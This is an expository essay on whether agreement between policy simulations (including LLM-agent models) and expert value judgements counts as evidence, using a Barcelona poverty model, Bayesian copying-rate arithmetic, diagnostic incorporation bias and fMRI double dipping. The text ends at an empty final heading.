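# When a simulation agrees with the experts: circularity in simulated evidence about policies and values

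## What does it mean for a simulation to confirm an expert's judgement about a policy?

Researchers sometimes test a policy on a simulated population before a government applies it to a real one. In *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?*, Aguilera, Montes and colleagues (2024) did this for Barcelona. Legal specialists from non-profit organisations helped them label three rules as discriminatory against the poor, including a fine for sleeping in the street. They then coded these rules into a simulation of a small city. With the rules in force, simulated wealth became more unequal, and they wrote that the results "fit our expectations".

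How much the simulation's agreement adds to the specialists' judgement depends on what such a program does and who chose its contents.

### Why people simulate policies

Testing a policy by applying it to some people and not to others often fails. Gilbert, Ahrweiler and colleagues, who have built policy models for the British government and the European Commission, explain why in *Computational Modelling of Public Policy* (2018). Pilots are slow and expensive and need trained staff. A scheme that is open to everyone leaves nobody for a control group. It can also be unethical to withhold a benefit from one group, and worse to impose a disadvantage on one. It would be wrong, for example, to fine a random half of a city's rough sleepers just to measure the effect.

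A simulation can run the same artificial population through the next ten years twice, once with the policy and once without. Some simulations have changed real decisions. After the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, British farms could not move livestock for 20 days after an animal arrived. In a fairly simple model, the time taken to detect the disease mattered much more than the length of this standstill, and the government cut the standstill to six days. A later, more detailed model treated every business licensed to take water from a river basin in England as a separate decision-maker. It revealed many unwelcome and unanticipated effects of a planned reform, and the designers improved the reform.

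Gilbert and colleagues argue that exact predictions of social quantities are rarely possible, but that a model may still indicate the direction in which something will change. The Barcelona result is a claim about direction, so it is at least the kind of claim they think a model can support.

### How an agent-based model works

The Barcelona program is an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many individual agents follow rules and the modeller observes outcomes for the whole group after many steps. *Using Agent-Based Simulation to understand the role of values in policy-making*, by Perello-Moragues and Noriega, illustrates the parts of such a model with a small example about farmers who share a river.

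The modellers first create the agents. Each farmer has a farm of a certain size, some money, a crop that needs water, and a "mind-frame", which is either productivist or environmentalist. The modellers then write the rules of behaviour. An unhappy productivist who is short of money ignores the irrigation limits with a certain probability, and one who has money to spare buys more land if the policy permits it. An environmentalist always respects the limits and, once comfortably off, draws only half the water that the crop could use. The program then simulates thirty years. Every month it rains, the river flows and the farmers irrigate. Every year the farmers harvest, sell, and count as happy or unhappy according to their mind-frame. At the end, the modellers look at the outcome measures, which here are the river's flow, the farmers' average money and the share of farmers who are happy. The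 flow in year thirty results from all the farmers' withdrawals together and is not set directly by any line of code.

Simulations usually involve chance, for example in the agents' starting wealth, so a single run can be a fluke. Modellers therefore repeat the run with new random numbers and report an average and a spread. Aguilera and colleagues ran every combination of rules ten times. Repetition only addresses chance, though. If a rule of behaviour is wrong, it is wrong in all ten runs, and a narrow spread can make the error look like a solid finding.

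In the farmer model, somebody had to decide exactly when a farmer cheats. An LLM agent is a simulated person whose choices come from a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, instead of from hand-written rules. The modeller describes the person's role, personality, motives and memories in ordinary language, and the language model generates what such a person would do. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that the field has gone from 25 agents in a virtual town called Smallville to platforms that run thousands or even millions.

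Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SocioVerse2*, describe one step of such a simulation in detail, using households in 781 census tracts of Chicago:

1. The program updates the surroundings. In their example two new transit stations open and a news item goes out to the whole city.
2. Each household receives the part of this information that concerns it.
3. Each household makes a choice. The program sends the language model a text with the household's profile, what it has just observed and its own recent actions, and gets back an action and a reason. One household moves to another tract because "safety offsets low own-group share".
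4. The program carries out the moves all at once. In the example 93 households want to move and 37 do.
5. It records everything and starts the next step.

A hand-written rule can replace the language model in the third phase without any change to the other four. So using an LLM agent changes only one component, and people still design the rest.

*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) measured how much trading rules can change the results of a simulated market. Language models from 2025 played four buyers and four sellers. The value of the goods to each buyer, their cost to each seller and the payoffs stayed fixed, and only the trading rules changed. The agents achieved 88.6% of the possible gains from trade when a central mechanism collected and matched all bids, but 56.4% when they bargained in random pairs. The buyers' share of the gains varied even more, from 83.7% when sellers posted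 the prices to 14.3% when buyers posted them. A researcher using this market to find out whether buyers get a fair deal could therefore have reached either answer with the same agents, depending on the trading rules.

### Checking the program and checking the model

Modellers check simulations for two different kinds of error. Verification means checking that the program does what its designers intended. Validation means checking that the model represents its real target well enough for the purpose at hand. *The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK Government Analysis Function's guidance for official analysts, makes much the same distinction. It describes verification as comparing an analysis with its specification, and validation as assessing whether the analysis suits its intended use.

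The fine for sleeping in the street shows the difference between verifying code and validating a model. To verify the code, a programmer puts an agent on the street for a night and checks that the right sum leaves its account exactly once. To validate the model, someone has to find out how often real police issue such fines, how many people pay them, and what those who cannot pay do next. A program that deducts the fine correctly can still misrepresent how the police and the people they fine behave.

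*The AQuA Book* also requires someone independent of the analyst to do some of the checking. Academic practice is looser. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a systematic review of simulations with LLM agents, found that the field had not dealt adequately with validation, and suggested that language models may make the problem worse because their workings are hard to inspect.

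### Turning a value into a number

A value classification is a judgement, made before running the simulation, that a policy promotes or harms a stated value, such as "This fine discriminates against the poor". A simulation cannot calculate with a word like "equality", so the modellers also need a value measure, which is the number that represents the value.

Noriega and Plaza (2022), in *The Use of Agent-based Simulation of Public Policy Design*, use a city's water supply to show how a value is translated into a measurable goal. "Sustainability" becomes a goal for how much water each person uses in a year, and the city might set a target such as a 15% cut in domestic use over five years. In *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values*, they also allow a value to be expressed as a critical state that the system must reach or must never enter, so that the value is either met or not met.

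Perello-Moragues, Noriega and colleagues point out in *On three ethical aspects involved in using agent-based social simulation for policy-making* that the choice of indicators determines what a value means inside the model. Their indicators for social justice in water policy include the share of income that households spend on utilities and the percentage of households that use less than 100 litres per person per day. Suppose the price of water rises and poor families respond by washing less. Their bills may stay the same as a share of income while more of them fall below 100 litres. Social justice would then be unchanged by the first indicator but worse by the second.

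For equality the Barcelona modellers used the Gini coefficient. In words, it is the average gap in wealth between two people drawn at random, divided by twice the average wealth. To calculate it, line up n people from poorest to richest and write x_i for the wealth of the person in position i:

G = 2·sum(i·x_i) / (n·sum(x_i)) − (n+1)/n

G is 0 if everybody owns the same amount and 1 − 1/n, which is close to 1 in a large group, if one person owns everything. Debts can push it above 1. Four people who own 1, 2, 3 and 4 coins have 10 coins in total and a weighted sum of 30, so G = 60/40 − 5/4 = 0.25. Doubling everyone's coins doesn't change G, so G doesn't measure how poor the poorest are.

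If the poorest of the four is fined one coin, the holdings become 0, 2, 3 and 4, and G rises to 0.36. If the richest is fined instead, G falls to 0.19. Nobody in this example has changed their behaviour, lost a job or moved house, so G changed only because of who was fined. This can be worked out by hand, without a simulation.

### Where values enter a policy simulation

Perello-Moragues, Noriega and Plaza have written at length about how values get into models of this kind. Their work comes from the Barcelona research institute where most of the poverty model's authors work. Their papers locate values in three places: the motives of the agents, the means and ends of the policy, and the measure by which people judge the outcome. Noriega and Plaza's *Four Settings and a Proposal* lists four only because it counts means and ends separately.

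The farmer model includes all three. One imaginary group of policy-makers cares about productivity and wealth. It allows farms 10,000 cubic metres of water per hectare per year, lets them expand, and judges success by the farmers' average money. A rival group cares about conservation and fairness. It allows 1,000 cubic metres, forbids expansion, and judges success by the flow of the river. Under the first policy, the simulated farmers' money grows faster, but the river repeatedly drops below the level that environmental studies recommend. Each policy does well on the measure its side picked. A third measure, the spread of money among the farmers, is smaller under the second policy.

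The agents' motives matter just as much. Perello-Moragues and Noriega kept the first policy fixed and varied the share of productivist farmers. As that share rose, more farmers were happy, which the modellers had expected, since by their own definitions the policy matched productivist values. That result mostly restates the definitions, but another goes beyond them. When all the farmers were environmentalists, nearly half were happy even under this policy, which was designed for productivists, because they took so little water that the river stayed healthy. When productivists joined them and drew more, the environmentalists became unhappy. A single small model can therefore produce both a restatement of its premises and a result its makers found curious, and the two look alike in the output.

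Telling them apart matters more because modellers are not the only people who see the output. Noriega and Plaza distinguish an "epistemic" use of a policy simulation, to explore what an intervention does, from a "rhetorical" use, to bring stakeholders to agreement. A simulation that only restates its premises is useless for the first purpose but may still work very well for the second. Perello-Moragues and colleagues warn that officials can come to rely on a model while ignoring its assumptions, and in the worst case give up responsibility for the decision.

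The Barcelona case deserves a close look because of how the model was built. Montes, Curto and colleagues (2023) published the design in *An Agent-Based Model for Poverty and Discrimination Policy-Making* before the modellers had any results. They hypothesised that discrimination against the poor hinders the reduction of poverty. They planned to have non-profit organisations annotate each rule by how discriminatory it was, and they treated the rules as "proxies" for discrimination by institutions. The legal team of one such organisation, the homelessness charity Arrels Fundació, then helped to select and interpret the rules that went into the program.

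It is reasonable to choose people who know the law and the street for both jobs. But the same belief, that fining rough sleepers harms the poor, may have shaped the rule's label, the decision to include the rule, the code that deducts the fine, and the choice to measure wealth inequality. Verification would not catch this, because the program would be doing what its designers intended. Simulated inequality might then have risen even if the specialists were wrong about the real city.

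## When does agreement between an expert and a simulation count as evidence?

Agreement between a simulation and an expert supports a value classification only if the agreement is more probable when the classification is true than when it is false. So if simulated inequality in Barcelona would have risen whether or not the specialists were right about the real city, the rise is no reason to believe them more.

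The likelihood ratio measures the difference by dividing the probability of a result if a hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 does neither. Suppose a simulation agrees with 97 of every 100 true classifications and 93 of every 100 false ones. The ratio is 97/93, or about 1.04, so the simulation's agreement is almost no evidence that a classification is true. A report that a simulation agreed with the experts is not enough to calculate this ratio, because it includes neither rate.

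### An expert and an independent simulation

Suppose we treat it as a factual question whether a fine for sleeping in the street would make wealth in some city more unequal. Before anyone has looked into it, the probability that it would is 0.5. An expert who is right 80% of the time, about both harmful and harmless rules, then says that the fine is harmful. The likelihood ratio of this verdict is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.80.

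Next, a team simulates the fine with a model that is right 70% of the time. If the result is also "harmful", the ratio is 0.7/0.3 = 7/3, the odds rise to 28 to 3, and the probability is 0.90. If the result is "harmless", the ratio is 3/7, the odds fall to 12 to 7, and the probability is 0.63. So a simulation can be worth running even if it is less accurate than the expert.

Multiplying the ratios like this is legitimate only if the expert and the simulation are conditionally independent given the hypothesis. That means that the expert's verdict would be no help in guessing the simulation's result to somebody who already knew whether the fine was harmful. Write H for the claim, E for the expert's "harmful" and S for the simulation's "harmful". The condition is then:

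P(S | H, E) = P(S | H) and P(S | not H, E) = P(S | not H)

Two such sources still tend to agree. In the example, the chance that the simulation will output "harmful" rises from 50% to 62% once the expert has called the fine harmful, because that verdict makes it more likely that the fine really is harmful. The condition rules out a tendency to make the same mistakes. When the fine is harmless and the expert has wrongly condemned it, an independent simulation repeats the error 30% of the time, as often as it errs about any other harmless rule.

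This definition of independent evidence is not controversial. *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* (Fitelson, 2001) develops an account of independent support partly inspired by the philosopher C. S. Peirce. "Bayesian" here means that probabilities stand for degrees of belief, which evidence raises or lowers. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) cites a general consensus among probability theorists on how to define two independent pieces of evidence. Philosophers do disagree about what happens when the sources are not independent, or may be unreliable for the same reasons.

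### What copying does to agreement

Now let the simulation depend on the expert. With probability c, the copying rate, its result repeats the expert's verdict whatever the truth is. With probability 1 − c it works as before and is right 70% of the time. The expert has said "harmful". If that is true, the simulation agrees with probability c + 0.7(1 − c). If it is false, the simulation agrees with probability c + 0.3(1 − c). The likelihood ratio of agreement is therefore:

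(c + 0.7(1 − c)) / (c + 0.3(1 − c))

| Copying rate c | Chance of disagreement | Probability of harm after agreement | Probability of harm after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 19% | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 3.8% | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.80 | cannot occur |

The simulation that agreed with 97 in 100 true classifications and 93 in 100 false ones has a copying rate of 0.9. At a rate of 1, agreement adds nothing to the expert's word. Even a rate of 0.5 removes more than half the benefit, because agreement then raises the probability from 0.80 to only 0.84, compared with 0.90 when the simulation is independent.

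More surprisingly, the last column shows that disagreement remains equally strong evidence as copying increases. A simulation that copies the expert's verdict cannot contradict it, so if the two disagree, the simulation was not copying on that occasion and its result deserves the same weight as an independent one. Disagreement has probability 0.3(1 − c) if the fine is harmful and 0.7(1 − c) if it is harmless. Copying therefore makes disagreement rarer, but the factor 1 − c cancels in the ratio of these probabilities, which determines the strength of the evidence.

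When modellers share the specialists' beliefs, their finding that a policy did less harm than the specialists expected can count for as much as an outsider's, but a finding that it did the harm everyone expected counts for much less.

The constant 0.63 does need some assumptions, and real projects can break them.

Disagreement carries its full weight as evidence against the expert only if copying never misfires. Suppose that when modellers build the expert's verdict into the program, a programming error reverses the output one time in ten. At a copying rate of 0.9, most disagreements would then come from these errors, which have nothing to do with the real city. A disagreement would lower the probability that the expert is right only from 0.80 to 0.75. A surprising result therefore needs to be verified before anyone gives it weight.

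Copying must also be equally likely whether the expert is right or wrong, and it might not be. Some mistaken beliefs about poverty are so familiar that modellers build them in without noticing, while they model less familiar truths with more care. Suppose the copying rate is 0.9 when the expert is wrong and 0.5 when the expert is right. Agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.93, so it slightly lowers the probability that the expert is right, to 0.79, while disagreement raises it to 0.90. These rates are extreme, but they show that using a single copying rate is a simplification.

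Finally, even if the simulation does not copy the expert, their agreement counts as evidence only if their errors are independent. If both rely on the same wrong figure for how often the police issue fines, they will make the same mistake although neither copied the other.

The same reasoning applies if the copying happens after the simulation runs. Suppose a team always runs an independent simulation first and, when the result contradicts the expert, has probability c of reworking the model until it agrees. If the fine is harmful, the final version agrees with probability 0.7 + 0.3c, which equals c + 0.7(1 − c), the probability when the copying comes first. The two probabilities also match if the fine is harmless. A reader who sees only the published result can't tell which happened, but doesn't need to, because the evidence is equally weak either way. The copying rate therefore describes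 the whole process that led to the published result, not just the code.

### How an expert's verdict gets into a simulation

There are several routes, and a project can take more than one of them:

- The value measure may already contain what the classification condemns, so that agreement follows from the definitions.
- The modellers may write the harm into the coded rules, for example by making the fine fall only on agents who have nothing.
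- They may tune uncertain settings until the output looks right to the experts or matches data they already know.
- A language model that generates the residents' choices may have learned the experts' opinion from its training text, or the prompt may describe the fine as unjust.
- The team may try several versions and report the one that agrees.

The last route is easy to underestimate because every reported number can be correct. Suppose the team builds five versions of its model, each independent of the others and right 70% of the time, and publishes one that agrees with the expert if any does. At least one version will agree with probability 0.998 if the fine is harmful and 0.83 if it is harmless. The published agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 and brings the probability that the fine is harmful to 0.83. This calculation is generous to the team, since five versions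 of one model usually share most of their errors.

This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Claveau lists ordinary ways in which researchers' preconceptions about the right answer shape their results. Some search their data until the expected answer appears, and others revise an experimental procedure until its output fits what everyone already believes. A simulated city is also a stand-in for a real one, and Claveau warns that stand-ins can mislead, as when a drug acts on laboratory animals through a mechanism that humans lack.

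The rates of 0.5 and 0.9 are illustrations, and published studies seldom contain enough information to estimate their actual rates. But one can ask a modelling team a question that corresponds to the copying rate. If the specialists had said the same fine was harmless, would the team have built a model in which inequality did not change?

### Do more runs or more models help?

When one result is doubtful, it is natural to look for a second. According to what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. In the early 2000s, Bovens and Hartmann presented a model in which the thesis sometimes fails, so that two results from one instrument confirm a hypothesis more strongly than two results from separate instruments.

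In Claveau's simplified version of their model, a source is either reliable and always gives the right answer, or unreliable and gives a positive answer at random with a fixed probability. Suppose the hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5, each source has a 0.2 probability of being reliable, and an unreliable source gives a positive answer with probability 0.2.

One positive answer raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.69. A second positive answer raises it to 0.84 if it comes from a separate instrument, but to 0.88 if it comes from the same one. An instrument that answered at random would give two positives in a row only one time in 25, so the repetition makes it more likely that the instrument works, which in turn makes the hypothesis more probable. In general, a second positive from the same instrument supports the hypothesis more than one from a separate instrument whenever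 the probability that an instrument is unreliable, multiplied by the probability that an unreliable instrument gives a negative answer, exceeds one half.

Claveau replies that unreliable sources in science seldom give random answers. He imagines an economist who computes a correlation between unemployment benefits and unemployment, then runs the same command in the same software again. If a hidden common cause distorts the first figure, it distorts the second in the same way. Claveau therefore changes the model so that an unreliable source has a fixed bias towards either a positive or a negative answer. A second positive answer from the same source then adds nothing. With the numbers above, the probability stays at 0.69, while a positive answer from a separate source still raises it to 0.84. In this version, two fully independent sources always give stronger support than one source used twice.

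Bovens and Hartmann concede that their result "does not apply to unreliable instruments that do not randomize". Claveau's model is therefore usually the better fit for policy simulations, since repeated runs, like the ten in Barcelona, all use the same rules of behaviour, including any that are wrong.

A second model built by other people is more promising, though it may be only partly independent of the first. Claveau's example is the OPERA experiment, which in 2011 appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. He suggests that repeating it with the same equipment would have impressed nobody, because physicists suspected a systematic fault. Another group, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam with a different detector. A fault in the beam could still have affected its measurement, but a fault in OPERA's detector could not, and the official explanation did turn out to be a fault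 on OPERA's side. Two policy models that use different code but the same specialists and inequality measure would also be only partly independent. Their agreement would be some evidence against programming errors, but very little evidence that the specialists are right.

The dispute has since shifted to whether each small step towards independence helps. In Claveau's extended model, a step occasionally doesn't help, but only when a source has less than an 18% chance of being reliable. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argues that these exceptions come from an inconsistent way of measuring partial independence and disappear under a simpler measure. Osimani and Landes, in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, let reliable sources make random errors and biased sources occasionally deviate from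 their bias. The thesis still fails in their model, but in a considerably smaller range of cases.

One kind of exception matters more here because it can occur even when sources aren't poor. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, consider a source that is 75% likely to be reliable and a hypothesis with several testable consequences. Each consequence occurs only a third of the time when the hypothesis is true, and almost never when it is false. A first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.79. A second positive report from the same source, about a *different* consequence, lowers it to 0.67. Two consequences are unlikely to occur together even if the hypothesis is true, so a source biased towards positive answers explains the reports better.

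Similarly, if one policy simulation shows that a fine increases inequality, evictions, illness and unemployment, as the simulation's makers expected, the four results may reflect the model more than the fine. That depends on how often a harmful fine has all four effects. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". That seems right, but the rule still favours using a second model whose possible errors differ from the first model's.

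### The same fault in medical tests

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. They measure the accuracy of a diagnostic test by comparing its results with a reference standard, which is the best available judgment of who has the disease. Incorporation bias arises when that judgment is based partly on the result of the test being evaluated.

*Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) gives several examples. One study measured how well a blood protein, troponin T, predicts major cardiac events. These included heart attacks, which the study defined by raised troponin T. In another study, two cardiologists decided which patients had heart failure after looking at their chest X-rays. The study then reported that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. According to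 Kohn and colleagues, this shows only that the cardiologists gave heart size a lot of weight.

Incorporation inflates both standard measures of a test's accuracy, sensitivity (the share of sick people who test positive) and specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative). The likelihood ratio of a positive test is the sensitivity divided by one minus the specificity, so it is inflated too. In policy simulation the influence usually runs the other way, from the expert's verdict to the simulation, but it still inflates the agreement between them.

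The effect of incorporation varies widely. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) compared 487 studies of diagnostic tests and found incorporation in 24 of them. The diagnostic odds ratio, a summary measure of accuracy, was 1.4 times as high in those 24 studies as in the others, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 2.8, so the data are compatible with no inflation.

In a study of a new blood-infection test, *Analytical and Clinical Evaluation of a Fully Automated Direct-from-Whole-Blood Multiplex PCR Assay*, the researchers counted a microbe as present if at least two of five methods found it. The new test was one of the five, which made the comparison circular. When the researchers rebuilt the standard from the other four methods, the test's agreement with it fell from 95.74% to 95.65%. They needed this second calculation to know that the circularity had little effect.

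That calculation is not always possible. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation* reviews studies in traditional Chinese medicine that tested whether the tongue's appearance predicts a syndrome. In these studies, the tongue's appearance was, or may have been, part of the syndrome's definition. The review concludes that pooling or adjusting the published results cannot make the predictor independent of the diagnosis.

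The contrast is larger in dental software. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, examined 44 studies of programs that look for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In 33 studies, the researchers scored the program against a human reading of the same image, and in one more the reference could not be determined. One family of commercial software found 92.3% of the lesions that two readers had marked on the same X-rays, but 47.9% in another study, where specialists had diagnosed the disease from three-dimensional scans without seeing the program's results. The two studies also differed in size and patients, so the reference standard may not explain the whole gap.

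Alkhattab and Bokhary note that this is not incorporation bias in the strict sense, because they found no study in which the program's output influenced the human reading. The program and the dentist both worked from an image that doesn't show many of the lesions, and both missed them. Hiding the program's output from the dentist prevents incorporation, but it doesn't prevent the errors that come from sharing an image. In the same way, modellers who never hear the specialists' verdict cannot copy it, but if they learn about street policing from the same report as the specialists, they will repeat its mistakes.

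### Circular analysis in brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging divides the brain into about 100,000 small volumes, called voxels, and records a signal from each. Researchers typically pick out the voxels that respond in an interesting way and analyse those more closely. If they use the same data for both steps, the selection favours voxels in which random noise matches the hypothesis, and the analysis then finds the same match again. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) call this "double dipping" in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*.

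They showed this with a real experiment. People looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers selected voxels using all the data, then split the data in two and tried to tell from the brain signals which kind of object a person was seeing and which judgement the person was making. Accuracy was above 90% for both questions, where guessing would give 50%. They then ran the same analysis on random numbers instead of brain data and got equivalent results.

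When they selected voxels using one set of data and tested accuracy on another, accuracy fell to chance for both the random numbers and the type of judgement. Accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% but remained statistically significant. The circular analysis had therefore produced similarly high accuracy for a real effect, an effect that the better analysis could not detect, and pure noise.

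A second demonstration showed a subtler distortion. It simulated a brain region that was equally active under two conditions, A and B, but selected the region's voxels using a comparison that favoured A. A test for a difference between A and B was significant in 20 of 100 simulations, when a sound test would have been significant in about five. The region was real and the method of finding it was rigorous, so only the comparison between A and B was wrong.

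Kriegeskorte and colleagues also reviewed 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 gave too little information to tell. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were false, since a claim may not depend on the circular step and the distortion may be small. But they called circularity "the error that beautifies results" and noted that more attractive results are easier to publish. A policy simulation that agrees with respected experts has a similar advantage.

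Weak comparisons can cause the same problem as noise. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, defines a circular analysis as one that accepts a model because it passed a test it was almost certain to pass. In the terms of the copying model, the probability of agreement is close to 1 whether the hypothesis is true or false. Rubinov is concerned with researchers who present a supposedly new feature of brain networks as important after comparing real brains with a weak alternative, one that leaves out facts neuroscientists already know and that would produce the feature anyway. He found at least one such analysis in 56% of the studies he evaluated, and estimates very roughly that the problem has affected more than 3,000 studies in a decade.

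Rubinov's remedy is to compare a supposed discovery with a benchmark that includes everything already known. For the fine, this means comparing the simulated rise in the Gini coefficient with the rise that would occur if the poorest agents lost the money but nobody changed their behaviour. A city without the fine is too weak a benchmark, because taking money from the poorest agents raises the coefficient by arithmetic alone, as the example with four people and ten coins showed.

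## Is a value classification a prediction or a definition?

A simulation can confirm a value classification only if the classification is a prediction. A specialist who says "This fine discriminates against the poor" could mean any of three things, although the statement sounds like a prediction.

### Treatment, intention and consequence

The specialist may be describing how the rule treats people. A by-law that bans anyone without a registered address from sitting on a public bench singles out the poor in its text, whatever its effects. Or the specialist may be describing what the people who wrote the rule intended. The Barcelona team's label for such rules, "aporophobic", meaning hostile to the poor, sounds like an accusation of this kind, and the evidence for it would be speeches, minutes and emails. Finally, the specialist may be describing what the rule causes, for example that poor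 people end up with less money or worse health than they would otherwise have had.

A law's text, motive and effects can differ in whether they are discriminatory. Anatole France joked in an 1894 novel that the law, in its majestic equality, forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. Such a law treats everyone the same on paper, and lawmakers may only want clear footpaths, but nearly everyone it punishes is poor. A city might also pass a by-law out of open contempt for rough sleepers and never enforce it. The text and motive would be discriminatory, but nobody's wealth would change. European lawyers make a related distinction between direct discrimination, which concerns treatment, and indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage.

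A simulation of consequences can test only the claim about what the rule causes. Somebody has to read the rule and watch officials apply it to check how it treats people, and investigate the people who wrote it to check what they intended.

A single labelling scheme can mix predictions and definitions. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), a study of the values behind clinical decisions, tags each possible choice in a medical dilemma by whether it promotes or violates values such as autonomy and beneficence. A choice promotes autonomy if it "upholds or expands the patient's right to make informed decisions", which concerns how the clinician deals with the patient. It promotes beneficence if it advances the patient's well-being, which depends mostly on the outcome. A simulation of patients' recovery could therefore contradict a beneficence tag but not an autonomy tag,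 because a patient who makes an informed choice and then dies has still had the choice.

### A dilemma about measures

Suppose the specialist does mean a consequence. There is still an argument that a simulation's agreement cannot support the label:

1. Somebody has to choose a value measure to stand for the label.
2. The measure captures either what the label already means or something else.
3. If it captures what the label means, any policy that deserves the label moves the measure as a matter of wording, so the simulation was bound to agree.
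4. If it captures something else, the simulation could have disagreed, but its result concerns that other thing.
5. Agreement is therefore either guaranteed or beside the point.

The Gini coefficient can fail in either way, depending on what "discriminates against the poor" means. If it means "takes money from those who have least", the rise in the coefficient follows arithmetically from the coded fine and only repeats the label. If it means "makes people worse off because they are poor", the coefficient measures something else. When the richest of the four people with 1, 2, 3 and 4 coins wins five more in a lottery, nobody suffers discrimination, but the coefficient rises from 0.25 to 0.42, more than it does when the poorest pays a fine of one coin.

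Dignity is harder to measure. Modellers might use need satisfaction, the share of simulated people who have enough food, sleep and shelter. If "dignity" just means having these things, a hostel that provides them promotes dignity by definition. Most people mean more than that. If the hostel made its guests undress for a search in front of the queue, need satisfaction would rise as before, so the simulated result would still count in favour of a policy that many guests would find degrading.

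The number of data requests is an equally poor measure of privacy. If a benefits office replaces twelve questions with one demand for full access to the applicant's bank account, its requests fall from twelve to one, but almost any applicant would say that privacy has got worse. If a specialist had praised the reform simply because the office now asks less often, the lower count would not be independent evidence that the specialist was right.

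Shared wording is not enough to guarantee agreement, though. Even if everyone agreed that equality means only a low Gini coefficient, a particular policy might not lower it. A cap on rents, for example, might lead landlords to sell, which could leave tenants poorer. Agreement is guaranteed only when the label and the measure both describe what the coded rule does directly, as with the fine. If the label is a prediction of how people will respond, it can be wrong even when it has the same meaning as the measure.

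A measure can be good evidence about a concept without defining it, so the choice between "what the label means" and "something else" is also too stark.

### Can several indicators capture one concept?

Psychologists faced this problem earlier, with psychological tests. A test score is not anxiety itself, but some tests seem to measure anxiety. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl explained how this is possible in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). On their account, a concept like anxiety gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of general claims that link it to other concepts and to things people can observe. For instance, anxious people should sleep badly before an operation and calm down when the danger passes. Researchers validate a test by checking whether its scores behave as these claims predict. The more of the predictions come true, the better the evidence that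 the test measures anxiety.

For privacy, the indicators could include the number of requests, the sensitivity of the data, the number of officials who can see the data, and whether applicants can refuse without losing money. None of these is privacy itself, but if a reform improves all four, it is hard to deny that privacy has improved. If only the number of requests improves, that number is probably misleading. The indicators have to be at least partly independent, since four counts from the same office log would all miss whatever the log leaves out. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued in 1959 that a measure should also not track things it isn't meant to measure. For example, a privacy index that rises whenever applicants receive more money is probably measuring contentment.

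This is the best reply to the dilemma, and I think it refutes the claim that agreement must be either guaranteed or irrelevant.

Checking one indicator against another only works if researchers do it on real people. In a simulation, the modellers write the links between the indicators. If their code calculates both dignity and need satisfaction from an agent's wealth, the two will rise together in every run, but this is not evidence about real people's dignity. A new policy can also break a link that used to hold. For example, the number of requests for personal information may track privacy quite well until a benefits office gets a target for fewer requests and meets it with one request to see a claimant's whole bank account.

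Cronbach and Meehl also saw that a failed prediction may mean that the test is bad, the network is wrong, or the experiment was faulty. A modelling team that dislikes a result can therefore blame the measure and choose another, which is one more way the expert's verdict can influence the published result.

### Words that describe and judge at once

People who say that a fine discriminates against the poor are usually condemning it as well as describing it. Even a perfect measure of unequal treatment would leave out the condemnation. Philosophers call concepts that both describe and evaluate "thick", a term that Bernard Williams made standard in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). "Cruel", "brave" and "exploitative" are thick, while "good" and "wrong" are thin because they evaluate but describe very little.

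Philosophers disagree about whether the description and the evaluation in a word like "cruel" can be separated. R. M. Hare thought they can. He took "cruel" to combine a description, roughly "causes suffering for its own sake or without concern", with disapproval, and thought somebody could learn the description without sharing the disapproval. John McDowell doubted this, arguing that an outsider who did not understand why people care about cruelty might be unable to tell which new acts they would call cruel, because the acts may have nothing in common except from that evaluative point of view. Pekka Väyrynen has since argued that the evaluation is typically something speakers convey by using the word, rather than part of its meaning.

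If Hare is right, a simulation can test whether the description applies and leave the condemnation to people. If McDowell is right, we can't rely on a formula fixed in advance to apply the concept correctly to new cases, which are what a simulated city is meant to produce. Somebody who understands the concept would then have to look at what happened to the simulated people as well as the final number. That seems sensible on either view, since anyone reading the hostel's rules would notice a search carried out in front of the queue, which the need-satisfaction score wouldn't show.

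### How researchers turn values into functions

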